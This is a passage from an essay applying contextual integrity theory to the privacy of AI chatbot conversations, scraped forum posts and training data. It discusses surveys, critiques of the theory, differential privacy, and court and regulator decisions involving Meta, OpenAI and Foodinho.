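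The finding on sensitivity is less ambiguous. About 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They rated these conversations as more sensitive than emails and social media posts, less sensitive than texts and phone calls, and about as sensitive as their browsing history. The similarity to browsing history fits Nissenbaum's case for keeping search histories confidential.

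### Surveys from other countries

Outside the United States, researchers have mostly asked about other kinds of data. In *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, Gerdon (2024) compared Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. The scenarios described health, location, energy or social media data going to university researchers, an internet company's researchers or public agencies, on condition of an opt-in, an opt-out or an ethics board. According to *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025), an account of that year's symposium on contextual integrity, the 1,682 respondents differed considerably by country. Germans were markedly reluctant to share under some of the conditions, while the British were mostly negative and wanted more control over their own data. Vitak et al. (2023) ran a similar survey in the United States and the Netherlands, which have very different privacy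 laws, and again identified contextual factors behind people's concerns.

These results conflict with the flat pattern that Tran and colleagues found. They also make it risky to apply an American survey to a chatbot used worldwide.

Work on chatbots themselves has lagged but is growing. Researchers from the United States and Saudi Arabia presented a draft vignette survey of generative AI users at the same symposium. The audience asked how to describe the sender, a problem that Tran and colleagues had avoided by naming ChatGPT, and nobody was sure of the answer. Naming the tool might be enough, or respondents might need to know its social role before they can apply any norm to it. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) lists five recent surveys of privacy and AI, including a Chinese one on medical consultations with language models and an American one on the permissions people give AI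 agents.

Flemings and Annavaram tested whether a language model could replace the respondents. They gave nine models background details about 1,000 people from those surveys and asked the models to predict each person's answers. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. For most of the questions, a correct prediction meant an exact match on a scale of four or five points, where random guessing would be right 20% to 25% of the time. People's stated attitudes to privacy were often not the most useful detail to give the model. A model that fails on individuals could still get a population's average right, but a provider that used its own chatbot instead of a survey would have little evidence to show a regulator.

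### Preferences and norms

Even a perfect survey would measure opinions, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu insist that opinions are not norms, so they treat a survey as only the start of an investigation. If a researcher asked taxpayers how they felt about the tax office seeing their salaries, the average might well fall below 50. The flow would still follow the norm, and most of them would be annoyed to learn that a neighbour had avoided disclosing theirs.

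Tran and colleagues asked whether an information flow was appropriate, which comes closer to identifying a norm than asking whether someone would mind it. But their respondents were judging the use of their own data, and probably gave some weight to their own convenience.

Disagreement is harder to deal with. The appropriateness ratings averaged 37.6 across all the scenarios, with a standard deviation of 31.3, so a good many were probably above 50. The assessor should first check whether people's roles or countries explain the split. If Germans and Britons disagree, they may have different norms, and a provider may need different rules in the two countries. If patients and insurers disagree about medical records, the assessor should ask what each side stands to gain. If neither role nor country explains the disagreement, there may be no settled norm yet, and letting each person choose becomes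 much more attractive. The disabled users who were divided over whether to confide in an AI assistant may be an example.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that experts may have to settle some norms by discussion, and mention academics, government representatives and industry professionals. The list is odd because it leaves out people who have, for example, told a chatbot about their brother's drinking, and who know something about the subject that none of these groups can supply.

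Survey respondents also give up nothing by refusing to share their data. Tran and colleagues tried to put a price on refusal by offering an imaginary chatbot subscription worth $200 a month, but willingness to hand over email rose only from 16.6 to 24.7. Some of the same people would surely connect their inboxes to a real agent that answered their messages. That wouldn't make their survey answers insincere, because a person can use a service and still think its terms are wrong. But a researcher who wants to know how firmly people hold a norm should also talk to those who have faced the choice.

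### Mistaking resignation for acceptance

The word "expect" has two meanings that are easy to confuse in a survey. A commuter may expect the train to be late, which is a prediction, and also expect the railway to run it on time, which is a demand. Norms concern the second kind of expectation.

Tran and colleagues asked respondents both what they expected to happen to their chats with bots like ChatGPT and what they considered appropriate. Respondents tended to disagree that their chats would stay private, with an average of 40.0, and also tended to disagree that sharing them was appropriate. These averages don't prove that the same people gave both answers, but they suggest that many users expect their chats to be shared and disapprove of it. If the researchers had asked only for a prediction, a company could have reported that its users expect it to share their conversations.

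Resigned people are also less likely to show Nissenbaum's symptom, because they are no longer surprised and may not bother to complain. When a practice is widely known and seldom protested, an assessor should therefore ask whether people could do anything about it and how they react when offered a real alternative.

### Expectations that companies have shaped

Companies can influence the evidence more directly. In their review *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein found that people's concern about privacy is malleable and that companies and governments can manipulate it. A provider can do this openly. If it trains on conversations by default for five years and mentions this in its settings, people will get used to it. The provider can then commission a survey, find that most users expect training and present the result as the norm. European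 regulators' refusal to treat a notice as enough only partly protects against this, because a habit of several years is harder to discount than a notice.

Contextual integrity is particularly vulnerable to this tactic because it presumes that entrenched norms are legitimate. A provider that can keep a practice going long enough may benefit from this presumption. Nissenbaum anticipates a related complaint from critical theorists, who would say that practices become entrenched because powerful people favour them. She hopes that the ethical evaluation in her fourth thesis will expose such cases. It may, but by then critics would have to argue against a practice that the provider should have had to justify.

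Researchers therefore need to date their evidence about norms, and the best evidence comes from before the provider could influence it. Counsellors kept confidences long before chatbots existed, so their norm can't be a product of a company's default settings. A survey from early 2025 is less independent, because ChatGPT was already more than two years old, but it at least predates the ads. Where only recent evidence exists, researchers can tell people exactly what happens to their conversations before asking for a rating, and can compare long-standing users with people who have never used the service. If non-users object to training on conversations and long-standing users don't, the long-standing users may have learned that it is harmless or may have given up objecting, and researchers would have to ask them which.

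## Judging whether a flow that breaks a norm is legitimate

People expect both counsellors and friends to keep a confidence, so a provider that trains on the woman's conversation about her depression and her brother's drinking breaks an entrenched norm. Nissenbaum treats such a breach as a prima facie violation, meaning that the practice is presumed wrong unless further argument shows otherwise. She says the same of a priest who repeats a confession, though it is hard to imagine an argument that would justify doing so.

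Shvartzshnaider and Duddu call finding a breach descriptive work and judging it normative work. A sociologist could establish that the provider has broken a norm. To judge the breach, an assessor also has to say what is good or bad about the new flow, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that.

### Interests, values and purposes

Nissenbaum's evaluation has three layers, starting with the interests of everyone affected. Privacy advocates usually point to harms such as identity theft and embarrassment, and researchers have added harms that build gradually, such as a growing sense of helplessness. A fair assessment must also include the people who would gain. For medical records, Nissenbaum mentions employers who want the healthiest candidates, marketers with a new drug to sell, and dating site users who want healthy partners. Many privacy debates go no further than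 weighing these interests against each other.

The next layer is ethical and political values, such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech. A flow can be unjust as well as harmful. If an employer learns that an applicant has been depressed and rejects her for it, losing the job harms her. If her depression has no bearing on the work, the rejection is also unfair, even if she finds a better job the next day.

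The last layer, the purposes of the social context, most distinguishes the theory from other approaches. Nissenbaum credits the influence of Priscilla Regan, who wrote about privacy's value to society as a whole. If patients stop trusting their doctors, health care works less well, and an assessor should count that loss even if no particular patient's embarrassment outweighs what a marketer would gain. The purposes of a context can also count against the data subject. Health officials who combine many patients' reports may be able to trace an illness to a toxic chemical or a restaurant with a dirty kitchen, which is a good reason to pass the reports on even if some patients object.

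Nissenbaum gives no formula for combining the three layers. The assessor compares the old and new practices on each and recommends whichever practice is morally better overall.

### The presumption for entrenched norms

Nissenbaum begins the comparison by presuming that the entrenched norm is legitimate, and she expects supporters of the new practice to justify it. She thinks entrenched norms, though not necessarily the best possible, usually reflect a compromise between people with different interests, and that it would be rash to discard one without a reason. The presumption matters most when the evidence is thin, because the assessor then favors the entrenched norm if neither side can prove its case.

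In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum described the evaluation as a contest between an established practice and its challenger. While presenting the theory, she came across many practices that had no reasonable precursor, and in 2019 she conceded that the evaluation doesn't need a precursor. An assessor can describe the new flow with the five parameters and then consider interests, values and purposes directly.

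This concession is useful for chatbots because a provider can no longer escape evaluation by claiming that its product has no precedent. But it also creates a problem that Nissenbaum doesn't discuss. Without an older practice, there is no entrenched norm to presume legitimate, so the provider has no presumption to overcome. Companies therefore have a reason to describe their services as unprecedented, which is the habit Mussgnug warned against.

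### Three ways to train on the conversation

The provider could use the woman's conversation in several ways, and they don't all deserve the same verdict.

| What the provider does | Verdict | Facts that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its next general model on the conversation as written | Illegitimate | Probably none that a provider could realistically show |
| Trains its next general model after removing identifying details | Illegitimate on present evidence | Proof that the removal works and that people who know about the training confide just as much |
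| Removes the details and trains a model used only in mental health care | Legitimate if she agrees and independent experts have approved the plan | Reuse of the model elsewhere, no benefit to patients, or a fall in how much people confide |

Training on the conversation as written does badly on all three layers. The provider gets more material, and later users may get better advice. The woman runs a small risk that the model will repeat something someone who knows her would recognise, and her brother runs the same risk without knowing it. One conversation makes almost no difference to a model, so it is fairer to compare the benefits of training on millions of conversations with the risks to everyone in them. Even then, a model doesn't need to know people's names or where they drink to learn how to advise a worried sister, so the provider is imposing a risk that it could easily reduce. People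 in the worst trouble also tend to reveal the most, so they unfairly bear most of the risk for a product that everybody uses. Anyone who knew about the practice would have a good reason to hold back.

If the provider successfully removes identifying details, the conflict of interests becomes much milder. But OpenAI's filter can miss some details, and an unusual enough family story can identify people without names. If the filter is very good, the flow's legitimacy depends mostly on whether people would confide less if they knew what happened to their conversations.

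Nissenbaum offers no figures for her claim that fearful patients withhold information, and chatbot users may behave differently. A few of the disabled people Taheri and colleagues interviewed told their assistant less because of the company behind it. Many people still ask ChatGPT about their health, but some of them surely don't know that the company may train on their chats, so their openness is poor evidence of what they would do if they knew.

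A provider could test this by telling one group of volunteers that it will never train on their conversations, telling another that it will do so after removing identifying details, and comparing how much the two groups reveal about their problems. If there were no difference, the case against this kind of training would be much weaker. Some unfairness would remain, but perhaps not enough to outweigh better advice for millions of people. Without such evidence, the presumption in favour of the entrenched norm decides the matter against the provider. An assessor who rejected the comparison with counsellors and friends would have no presumption to rely on, and might reasonably judge the two sides equally strong.

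If the model will be used only in mental health care, the purposes of that context partly support training it on the woman's conversation. She wrote to the chatbot because she needed help, and the model could help others in her position. Medicine has long allowed some research on patients on similar grounds, after expert review. The provider should still ask her permission, because leaving one conversation out of a training set, unlike failing to report a case of tuberculosis, endangers nobody.

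The word "only" matters because a company can easily copy a model into a companion app or an advertising system, and its promises may not last. OpenAI, for example, loosened its rules for health conversations within a year. The provider would also have to show that the model actually helps patients, not just call it mental health care. If the flow led people to confide less, the assessor would have to judge whether the better tool helped care more than the lost trust harmed it.

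### What an assessor misses by looking for breaches

Van de Poel argues in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022) that the theory's conservatism is a problem when technology reinforces old injustices. Suppose doctors in some country customarily tell husbands about their wives' illnesses. If a hospital there uses an AI system to send every husband a weekly summary, the summaries break no norm, and an assessor who looks only for breaches will approve the system.

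Van de Poel was responding to Elizabeth O'Neill's *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022), which proposed extending the theory beyond privacy. O'Neill defends a "principled presumptive conservatism", which favours existing practices but includes a way to re-evaluate them. In a 2023 reply to van de Poel, she argued that her approach can balance caution with the need for change. Mussgnug also defends a moderate conservatism about AI.

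An assessor who applied the three layers would certainly condemn the weekly summaries, because the wives lose control over what their husbands know, the practice treats women as less than equal, and some of the wives will avoid the doctor. But Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, points out that under the usual procedure an assessor reaches the moral questions only after flagging a departure from the norm. A practice that follows a bad norm is therefore never morally evaluated.

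If, as Nissenbaum conceded in 2019, an evaluation doesn't need an older practice for comparison, it doesn't need a breach either, so an assessor could examine the summaries on their merits. Nobody has time to do this for every ordinary flow, but it would be sensible at least when a company automates an old custom on a large scale, or when the people whom a norm disadvantages complain about it.

### Norms that serve the powerful

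The hospital example also illustrates the complaint that norms become entrenched because they suit the powerful. In *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, McDonald and Forte (2020) want researchers who study how people use computers to start from people's vulnerabilities instead of from norms. Even supporters of contextual integrity find its treatment of power incomplete. According to Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, speakers at the 2025 symposium broadly agreed that the theory covered power too little. One of them, Gianclaudio Malgieri, suggested adding parameters for vulnerability and lowering the threshold for treating someone as vulnerable as the imbalance of power grows.

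This is a fair criticism, but giving up the presumption altogether would probably hurt the people it is meant to help. Many entrenched norms restrain the powerful. Confidentiality, for example, binds doctors, lawyers and priests, who know a great deal about people who depend on them. If new practices could break such norms without justification, the main beneficiaries would be companies with the means to introduce them.

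A better response is to ask whom a norm protects and who could shape it. The custom of telling husbands about their wives' illnesses benefited the husbands, and wives had little say in it, so an assessor should give it very little weight. The norm that protects the woman's conversation restrains a large company on behalf of someone who came to it for help, so the objection from power is no reason to discount that norm.

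### When careful assessors disagree

The sociologist James Rule raised another objection in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*. According to Prégent, Rule thinks even reasonable observers have almost no chance of agreeing on which norm should prevail. An assessor has to choose a context, a norm within it and a view of the context's purposes. Someone with different politics could choose differently, and a dishonest assessor could choose whatever produces the desired verdict.

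Prégent illustrates this with Nissenbaum's comparison between search engines and libraries. Magazines and television news also give the public information, and their norm is open access, so an assessor who compared search engines with them might see nothing wrong with tracking people's searches. Even an assessor who chose libraries for the comparison could take the governing norm from the USA Patriot Act, which allowed the government to obtain borrowing records after the attacks of September 2001.

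Neither alternative is very convincing. Open access is a norm about what a magazine publishes and doesn't cover who may know which articles a person has read, and the Patriot Act is a statute, not a norm.

Prégent's argument about purposes is stronger. Nissenbaum describes the purposes of American health care in terms of people's health, but someone who looked at how the system runs could say its purposes include efficient diagnosis and getting drugs to market quickly. The same dispute could arise over the woman's conversation. One assessor might think that, while therapists are scarce, getting cheap help to as many people as possible matters most, and so might accept training once the identifying details are removed. Another might care more about preserving a place where people can speak freely. An experiment on how much people confide would narrow the disagreement, but the assessors would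 still have to decide how much trust to give up for wider access. They should still be able to agree that the provider should not train on her words with the names left in.

Prégent also argues that some socially disruptive technologies, such as the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web, change the values by which an assessor would judge them. She thinks that while those values are changing, contextual integrity provides no settled standard, so an assessor can judge the technology only afterwards. This may prove true of some uses of AI. But people who confide in a chatbot still seem to want useful advice and no reason to regret asking for it, as they would if they confided in a person. As long as they do, an assessor can judge a flow by whether it serves that purpose.

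The legal article *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) predicts that if courts adopted the theory as a legal standard, it would systematically favour companies that want data, even if the judges were neutral, because a vague standard rewards whoever can pay for the best lawyers and experts. A consent rule at least makes some cases easy, such as when a company never told anyone what it was doing. The article suggests that a ranking of values or a few absolute prohibitions would help, but says the result would probably no longer be contextual integrity.

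### A minimum standard of dignity

Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, propose adding a universal minimum to the theory. They take it from the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what each person is really able to do and be. A right to see a doctor is worth little, for example, to someone who has no way of reaching one. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a dignified life requires:

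- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, or the ability to reflect on and plan one's own life
- affiliation, or living with others as an equal
- living in relation to other species and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, including work and politics

Under this proposal, an information flow must suit its social context and leave everyone above a minimum level in all ten capabilities. A practice that makes it impossible for people to reach the minimum violates their dignity, even if local norms allow it. If a practice makes the minimum harder to reach in a way that can be remedied, the risk is high and the organisation must reduce it. An earlier version of the proposal, which Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider describe, ruled out trading one capability for another, so an employer couldn't defend a flow that damaged workers'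 relations with one another by showing that it improved their health.

Roemmich and colleagues also add purpose as a sixth parameter, much as Datta had proposed adding use. They argue that a general-purpose AI system can apply what it learned in one task to another while the original five parameters appear unchanged. For instance, a customer's angry exchange with a support chatbot might later influence how a model ranks job candidates.

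In a June 2026 conference talk, Roemmich and colleagues applied the idea to Foodinho, an Italian food delivery company in the Glovo group. Foodinho can use a customer's rating of a delivery to evaluate its service, which is normal in a market. It can also use the rating to evaluate the courier. In that case the rating still passes from the customer to Foodinho, but Foodinho is acting as an employer. Roemmich and colleagues judged it ambiguous whether this second use suited its context, so they considered dignity. They concluded that secretly profiling workers and then making automated decisions about their jobs threatens two capabilities, practical reason and control over one's environment. Their safeguards include notice, consent, and a chance for couriers to see and contest their ratings.

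Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already dealt with the real case. Its *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* records a €2.6 million fine in June 2021. Foodinho's "excellence system" scored couriers and used the scores to decide who could book delivery slots first, which shut some of them out of work. The GDPR permits such automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, and the Garante accepted that this exemption applied. It still found the practice unacceptable because Foodinho hadn't given couriers the required rights to have a human intervene, to put their own side and to contest the decision.

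The fine didn't solve the problem. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the Garante fined the company again in November 2024 over its handling of data about more than 35,000 couriers. The couriers still couldn't have a human review automated decisions, and the app had collected their locations when they weren't working.

The capabilities approach explains well why a hidden score is degrading. But the extension may not have been needed to find the fault, since the Garante had found it years earlier using the GDPR and Italian labour law. An assessor who identified the role in which Foodinho acted would also have noticed the change from seller to employer without a sixth parameter. Consent is also a weak safeguard for couriers who may lose shifts if they refuse.

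The minimum is also hard to locate. A courier who gets only the worst slots has less control over her working life, but Nussbaum's list doesn't define how much control is too little. Roemmich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to measure the thresholds and how stable they are. In the woman's case, training on her conversation with the identifying details removed probably wouldn't push her below any of the ten minimums, so the verdict would still depend on the norm and on how much people confide. The minimum would matter far more if an employer could use what she wrote to decide whether to hire her.

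### Whether the law's balancing test is more determinate

The legitimate interests test in data protection law also ends in a judgement about competing considerations. It looks more determinate than Nissenbaum's evaluation because an assessor has fewer things to weigh and doesn't have to say what a social context is for. Companies also have official guidance on applying the test, and a regulator or court can settle disputes about it, whereas nobody has that authority for contextual integrity.

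The GDPR and contextual integrity treat close cases differently. Under the GDPR, a company may proceed unless people's interests override its own, so an even balance favours the company, but under contextual integrity it favours the entrenched norm. If the provider removed identifying details and offered an easy opt-out, a regulator might well allow the training, whereas a contextual assessor would still ask for evidence that people wouldn't confide less. Contextual integrity therefore gives a more definite answer when the norm is clear and the evidence is thin, but a less definite one when assessors can't find a norm or disagree about the purposes of the context.

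The balancing test has these difficulties too. A regulator who asks what users could reasonably expect needs much the same evidence as an assessor looking for a norm, and has to deal with the same user resignation and company influence.

The Garante could apply a rule to Foodinho's automated decisions that was more specific than either method. Legislators had already decided that people subject to such decisions must be able to reach a human being and contest the result. Checking whether a courier can do that is much easier than deciding whether her rating serves the purposes of work.

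## Assessing data about people who never used the system

A woman who tells a chatbot about her brother's drinking can at least read the provider's terms and change a setting, but her brother can't if he has never used the chatbot. Many of the people whose words and troubles end up in training data are in his position. Nobody asked for their consent, so an assessor has to start from the flow of information itself.

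AI systems take in data about people who never used them in two main ways. Companies scrape text that people have published on the web, where anyone could already read it. AI agents also read private messages, which hardly anyone could read before, on behalf of one of the people in the exchange.

### Whether published text is free for any use

A developer that scrapes the web can argue that it took nothing private, because it only read pages that anyone could read.

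Contextual integrity rejects the defence that the information was public. "Public" describes, at most, who can receive the information, not the condition on which people passed it on or what others in that setting may do with it. A man who talks in a pub accepts that strangers may overhear him, but not that one of them will write down everything he says for a year.

Orrù's *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?* describes a plug-in that the Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, offered to Twitter users. It would alert them if someone they had chosen to monitor showed signs of suicidal intent. The plug-in read only public posts, yet the criticism was so widespread that the charity withdrew it within days. People's anger is evidence of a norm here, much as Nissenbaum would expect. But a similar service in New Zealand was reportedly widely accepted, so the posts being public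 can't explain both reactions.

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, distinguished publicly available text from text that its author meant for the general public. Some people write on an open page for their acquaintances. Others post to violate someone else's privacy, for example by publishing an enemy's home address. A programmer may make a phone number public on a code-sharing site so that other programmers can get in touch. Brown and colleagues concluded that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use.

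Part of their evidence was that attackers had extracted a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, a model that is now very old. But their distinction concerns what the author was doing when she wrote, so it doesn't depend on how much today's models memorise.

Their rule is probably stricter than contextual integrity requires. Someone who answers a question on a programming forum may be writing only for other programmers. A model that passes the answer on to more programmers serves the same purpose, and it's hard to name a norm it breaks.

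### Three views of reuse

Orrù compares three ways of judging such reuse, which are easier to tell apart with an example. A woman with kidney failure writes on an open support forum that dialysis leaves her too tired to work and that her husband is losing patience with her.

A rights-based view would give the patient a right she could waive. Orrù's example is the philosopher Thomas Ploug's proposed right not to be profiled by AI from public data without consent. Orrù doubts that people could use it. The patient would have to find out, perhaps years later, which companies held her post, and the companies would have no way to know whether she had consented. Her consent wouldn't cover relatives who share her predisposition to the disease. The right also covers only profiling, so people would need another right when a new technique appeared.

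A structural view asks public authorities to regulate how organisations handle data, so that less depends on the patient. Orrù takes it mainly from the German legal scholar Marion Albers, who separates data from information. Data are the recorded characters, and information is what someone learns from them in a particular setting. Other patients who read the post learn that its author is exhausted. An insurer could use the same characters to estimate how long she will live, which she never meant to tell anybody. Two other German scholars, Stephan Schindler and Gerrit Hornung, argue similarly that people who post a portrait aren't also publishing the measurements of their faces.

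This view handles data that looks harmless but reveals a lot well. Orrù mainly objects that it leaves regulators to proceed case by case, or to keep a list of forbidden purposes that will always be out of date. The view is also less useful against ordinary model training, because a developer who trains a general model usually isn't trying to learn anything about this particular patient.

The contextual test is whether information has left the setting where people shared it. Orrù likes it because it gives a general warning sign that doesn't depend on a list. She also reports the usual criticisms, that it derives what ought to happen from what people already do and that it resists change.

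Her own proposal combines the second and third views. A change of context would signal that a reuse needs extra care, and the organisation would then have to show convincingly that the reuse fits the norms of the original setting. The distinction between data and information would help decide whether it does. Her answer to the charge of conservatism is that legislators could change the norms where people need more protection.

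Treating a change of context as a warning sign rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows what it is collecting. People who were never asked can't object to something they haven't heard of. However, this test also flags harmless changes. A teacher who reads a politician's speech to a class has moved it from politics to education, and nobody minds. A scraper changes the context of nearly everything it copies, so the test would flag almost every page, and most of the effort would go into finding out what norms each source has.

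### A speech and a support forum

Suppose a scraper collects the kidney patient's post and, on the same day, a speech from a politician's website.

| | The politician's speech | The patient's post |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The politician | The patient and her husband |
| Sender | The politician | The patient |
| Intended recipients | Voters, opponents, reporters and anyone else | People with the same illness and those who care for them |
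| Information type | Her political views and record | Symptoms, treatment and trouble at home |
| Transmission principle | Open to anyone to repeat and criticise | In return for help from people in the same position |
| New flow | The developer trains a general model on the speech | The developer trains a general model on the post |
| Verdict | Legitimate | Illegitimate on present evidence |

The politician speaks so that people she will never meet can hear, quote and attack her. Political debate would suffer if she could choose who repeated her words. When a voter uses a model to find out what she said, that continues the flow she started, even if she dislikes the summary. She might well refuse consent if the developer asked for it, but the flow would still be appropriate.

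Politicians like to illustrate their speeches with stories about constituents. If a speech mentions a constituent's benefit claim, that constituent is another data subject, and the politician's own public role doesn't entitle her to waive his privacy.

The forum is open too, but its reason is that newly diagnosed people need to find it. Its norm is presumably that readers may use what they learn and pass on the advice, but shouldn't repeat a member's story elsewhere. An assessor could check this against the forum's rules and how members reacted when a journalist or researcher quoted them.

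Training on the post as written breaks that norm, and the objections to training on the woman's chatbot conversation apply here too. Forum members who know about the training may also write less, which would leave the next newcomer with less to read. Without evidence that members would keep writing as freely, the training is not justified under contextual integrity.

The verdict could change if members chose to contribute their posts. Orrù mentions a proposal by Jennifer Nicholas and colleagues to limit mental health research on social media to data that users have explicitly donated. But the patient could donate only her own story, so someone would have to remove her husband's.

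A developer can follow this norm more easily than a chatbot provider can sort its users' conversations, because the developer chooses which sites to scrape before collecting anything, and the name of a kidney patients' forum usually makes its context clear. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI told the Italian regulator that it excluded websites containing large volumes of personal data. Excluding whole sites works less well for huge general platforms, which may host both a patients' group and a football group, and it misses posts copied to other sites.

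### The case for training on the forum anyway

Models trained without patients' forums would miss practical knowledge that textbooks on kidney failure lack, such as how to get through a working day after dialysis. Someone who lives far from any support group might get that knowledge only from a chatbot. The forum exists to help patients, so its purpose partly supports the developer's use of it. Developers who followed Brown and colleagues' rule strictly would lose a great deal of informal writing, and their models would probably interpret ordinary people's language less accurately.

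The developer can add that one post among billions hardly matters, because it barely changes the model's weights and the finished model will almost certainly never repeat it. OpenAI made a related argument to the Garante. It said its method of removing duplicates meant that the model learned only from information appearing several times on the web, which made it less likely to process data about ordinary people.

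Brown and colleagues give reasons to doubt that repetition is a good guide to whether information is private, since information can appear many times and still belong inside a group. A company may share its credit card number with a hundred employees, and the number is no less secret. More than 300 journalists wrote to one another about the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for a year before any of it became public.

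A developer can turn the small weight of one person's text into a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A training method A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of models that it might produce,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one record can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so someone studying the model can learn very little about whether the patient's post was in the training set.

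The guarantee covers one record, but it is hard to decide what counts as one. If the patient wrote 30 posts about her illness and each is a record, the developer has to apply the bound 30 times. The factor becomes e^(30 × 0.1), or about 20, which guarantees her very little privacy. The developer could instead treat everything one member wrote as a single record. That would protect the patient's own posts well, but other members mention her in their replies, and her husband has no record. Brown and colleagues conclude that differential privacy can't by itself guarantee privacy in ordinary language, because people constantly write about each other.

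If the patient's post makes no noticeable difference to the model, that is also a reason to leave it out, since the developer loses nothing noticeable. The effects of omitting or including thousands of posts do add up, so an assessor should compare the totals, as with chatbot conversations. A developer would have a respectable case if it had a strong guarantee for each member and evidence that members still wrote freely.

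### Meta's public posts before a German court

A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training its AI on European adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to begin.

Meta relied on legitimate interests, so the court applied the three-part test. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court accepted that Meta had a real and precise interest in building an assistant, and that anonymised data or users' chats with Meta's AI alone would have produced an inferior product.

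In its balancing, the court gave considerable weight to the posts already being public. Anyone could find them with a search engine, so it didn't expect training to cause new trouble in people's social or working lives. This is a milder form of the scraper's defence, because the court treated publicity as reducing the harm without concluding that people had lost every claim over their posts.

The court was more careful about what users could expect. It did not accept AI companies' habit of scraping the web as evidence of what people may legitimately expect. Hamburg's data protection commissioner told the court that improving a service people already use differs fundamentally from building a separate model open to everyone. A contextual assessor would draw the same distinction. But the court did let Meta's own announcement set expectations. It found that users could expect the training only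 for posts made from 26 June 2024, the starting date that Meta had announced earlier that month and then postponed.

The court's treatment of the older posts shows how the legal test differs from contextual integrity. The court couldn't find that people had expected their posts to be used this way, but it allowed the use because other considerations outweighed the missing expectation. These included users' ability to object or make their posts private, and the EU's declared ambition to lead the world in trustworthy AI. Under contextual integrity, Meta would have had to overcome the presumption in favor of the norms people relied on when they posted.

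People who appear in somebody else's posts are in much the same position as the brother. The court acknowledged that they can't object, since only the account holder can, and that nobody can object on behalf of a school's or club's account. It still judged the intrusion slight. Meta had promised to remove details such as names and phone numbers, and the court cited the argument that information appearing only once in a huge dataset will probably never reappear. Heise online's *Cologne ruling* points out that faces in photographs would stay visible.

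The court's treatment of sensitive data is harder to accept. The GDPR in principle forbids using data about health, religion or politics, except data that a person has "manifestly made public". The court applied this exception to what users publicly post about themselves, which would probably cover the kidney patient if the same reasoning extended to her forum. Schindler and Hornung read the exception more narrowly, at least for portraits. The exception can't apply to the patient's husband, because he made nothing public. But the court held that for people like him, the ban takes effect only once they ask for their data to be removed.

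He can make that request only if he knows about the post and about the training. The court borrowed the idea from a ruling on search engines. A search engine can drop a link, but the court recognised that a company can delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent. The court wasn't certain of this point and indicated that it would refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice in a full trial. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable". According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the urgent ruling is final, but the parties can still bring a main action.

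### The Italian fine that did not survive

Italy's Garante had earlier tried to reach people without an account. In March 2023 it temporarily restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, and in April it set conditions for lifting the restriction. OpenAI had to explain the training to users and non-users, and let both object and have false information about them corrected or deleted. It also had to run a campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling people that it had probably collected their data. Most privacy notices are written for people who visit the company's website, but this campaign could also reach people who never had.

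OpenAI's campaign consisted of a newspaper interview with its technology chief, paid space in two papers and a web page. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI hadn't agreed the campaign with it beforehand. At a later hearing, OpenAI confirmed that non-users at first had no way to opt out, and that it added one after the Garante stepped in. It also argued that users had presumably suffered no harm, because it had received no complaints between November 2022 and March 2023. But the lack of complaints can't show whether OpenAI harmed people who had no idea it held their data.

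In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's appeal, lists the violations. The most relevant to non-users is that OpenAI hadn't shown that it had identified a lawful basis for training before training began. This finding concerns timing and proof, so a company that had chosen legitimate interests as its lawful basis before training, and documented the choice, might have avoided it without treating non-users any differently.

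On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine, so the court held that the Garante should have handed the case over. The court didn't examine the lawful basis for training or any of the other violations.

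The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga find this unpersuasive. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they argue that the ruling takes the case away from Italy without giving it to anyone else, because they doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a presence there. They warn that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating, could escape the same way by opening an EU office before any of them decides.

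The two cases give the kidney patient little guidance. The Cologne court ruled quickly, in a case about a platform that wanted to use its own users' posts, and the Rome court ruled only on jurisdiction.

### An email to a sister

Some weeks after the conversation with the chatbot, the brother emails his sister that he has started seeing an alcohol counsellor and asks her not to tell their parents. She has connected an AI agent to her inbox to answer invitations and find old receipts. The agent's provider would like to train its next model on the mail the agent reads.

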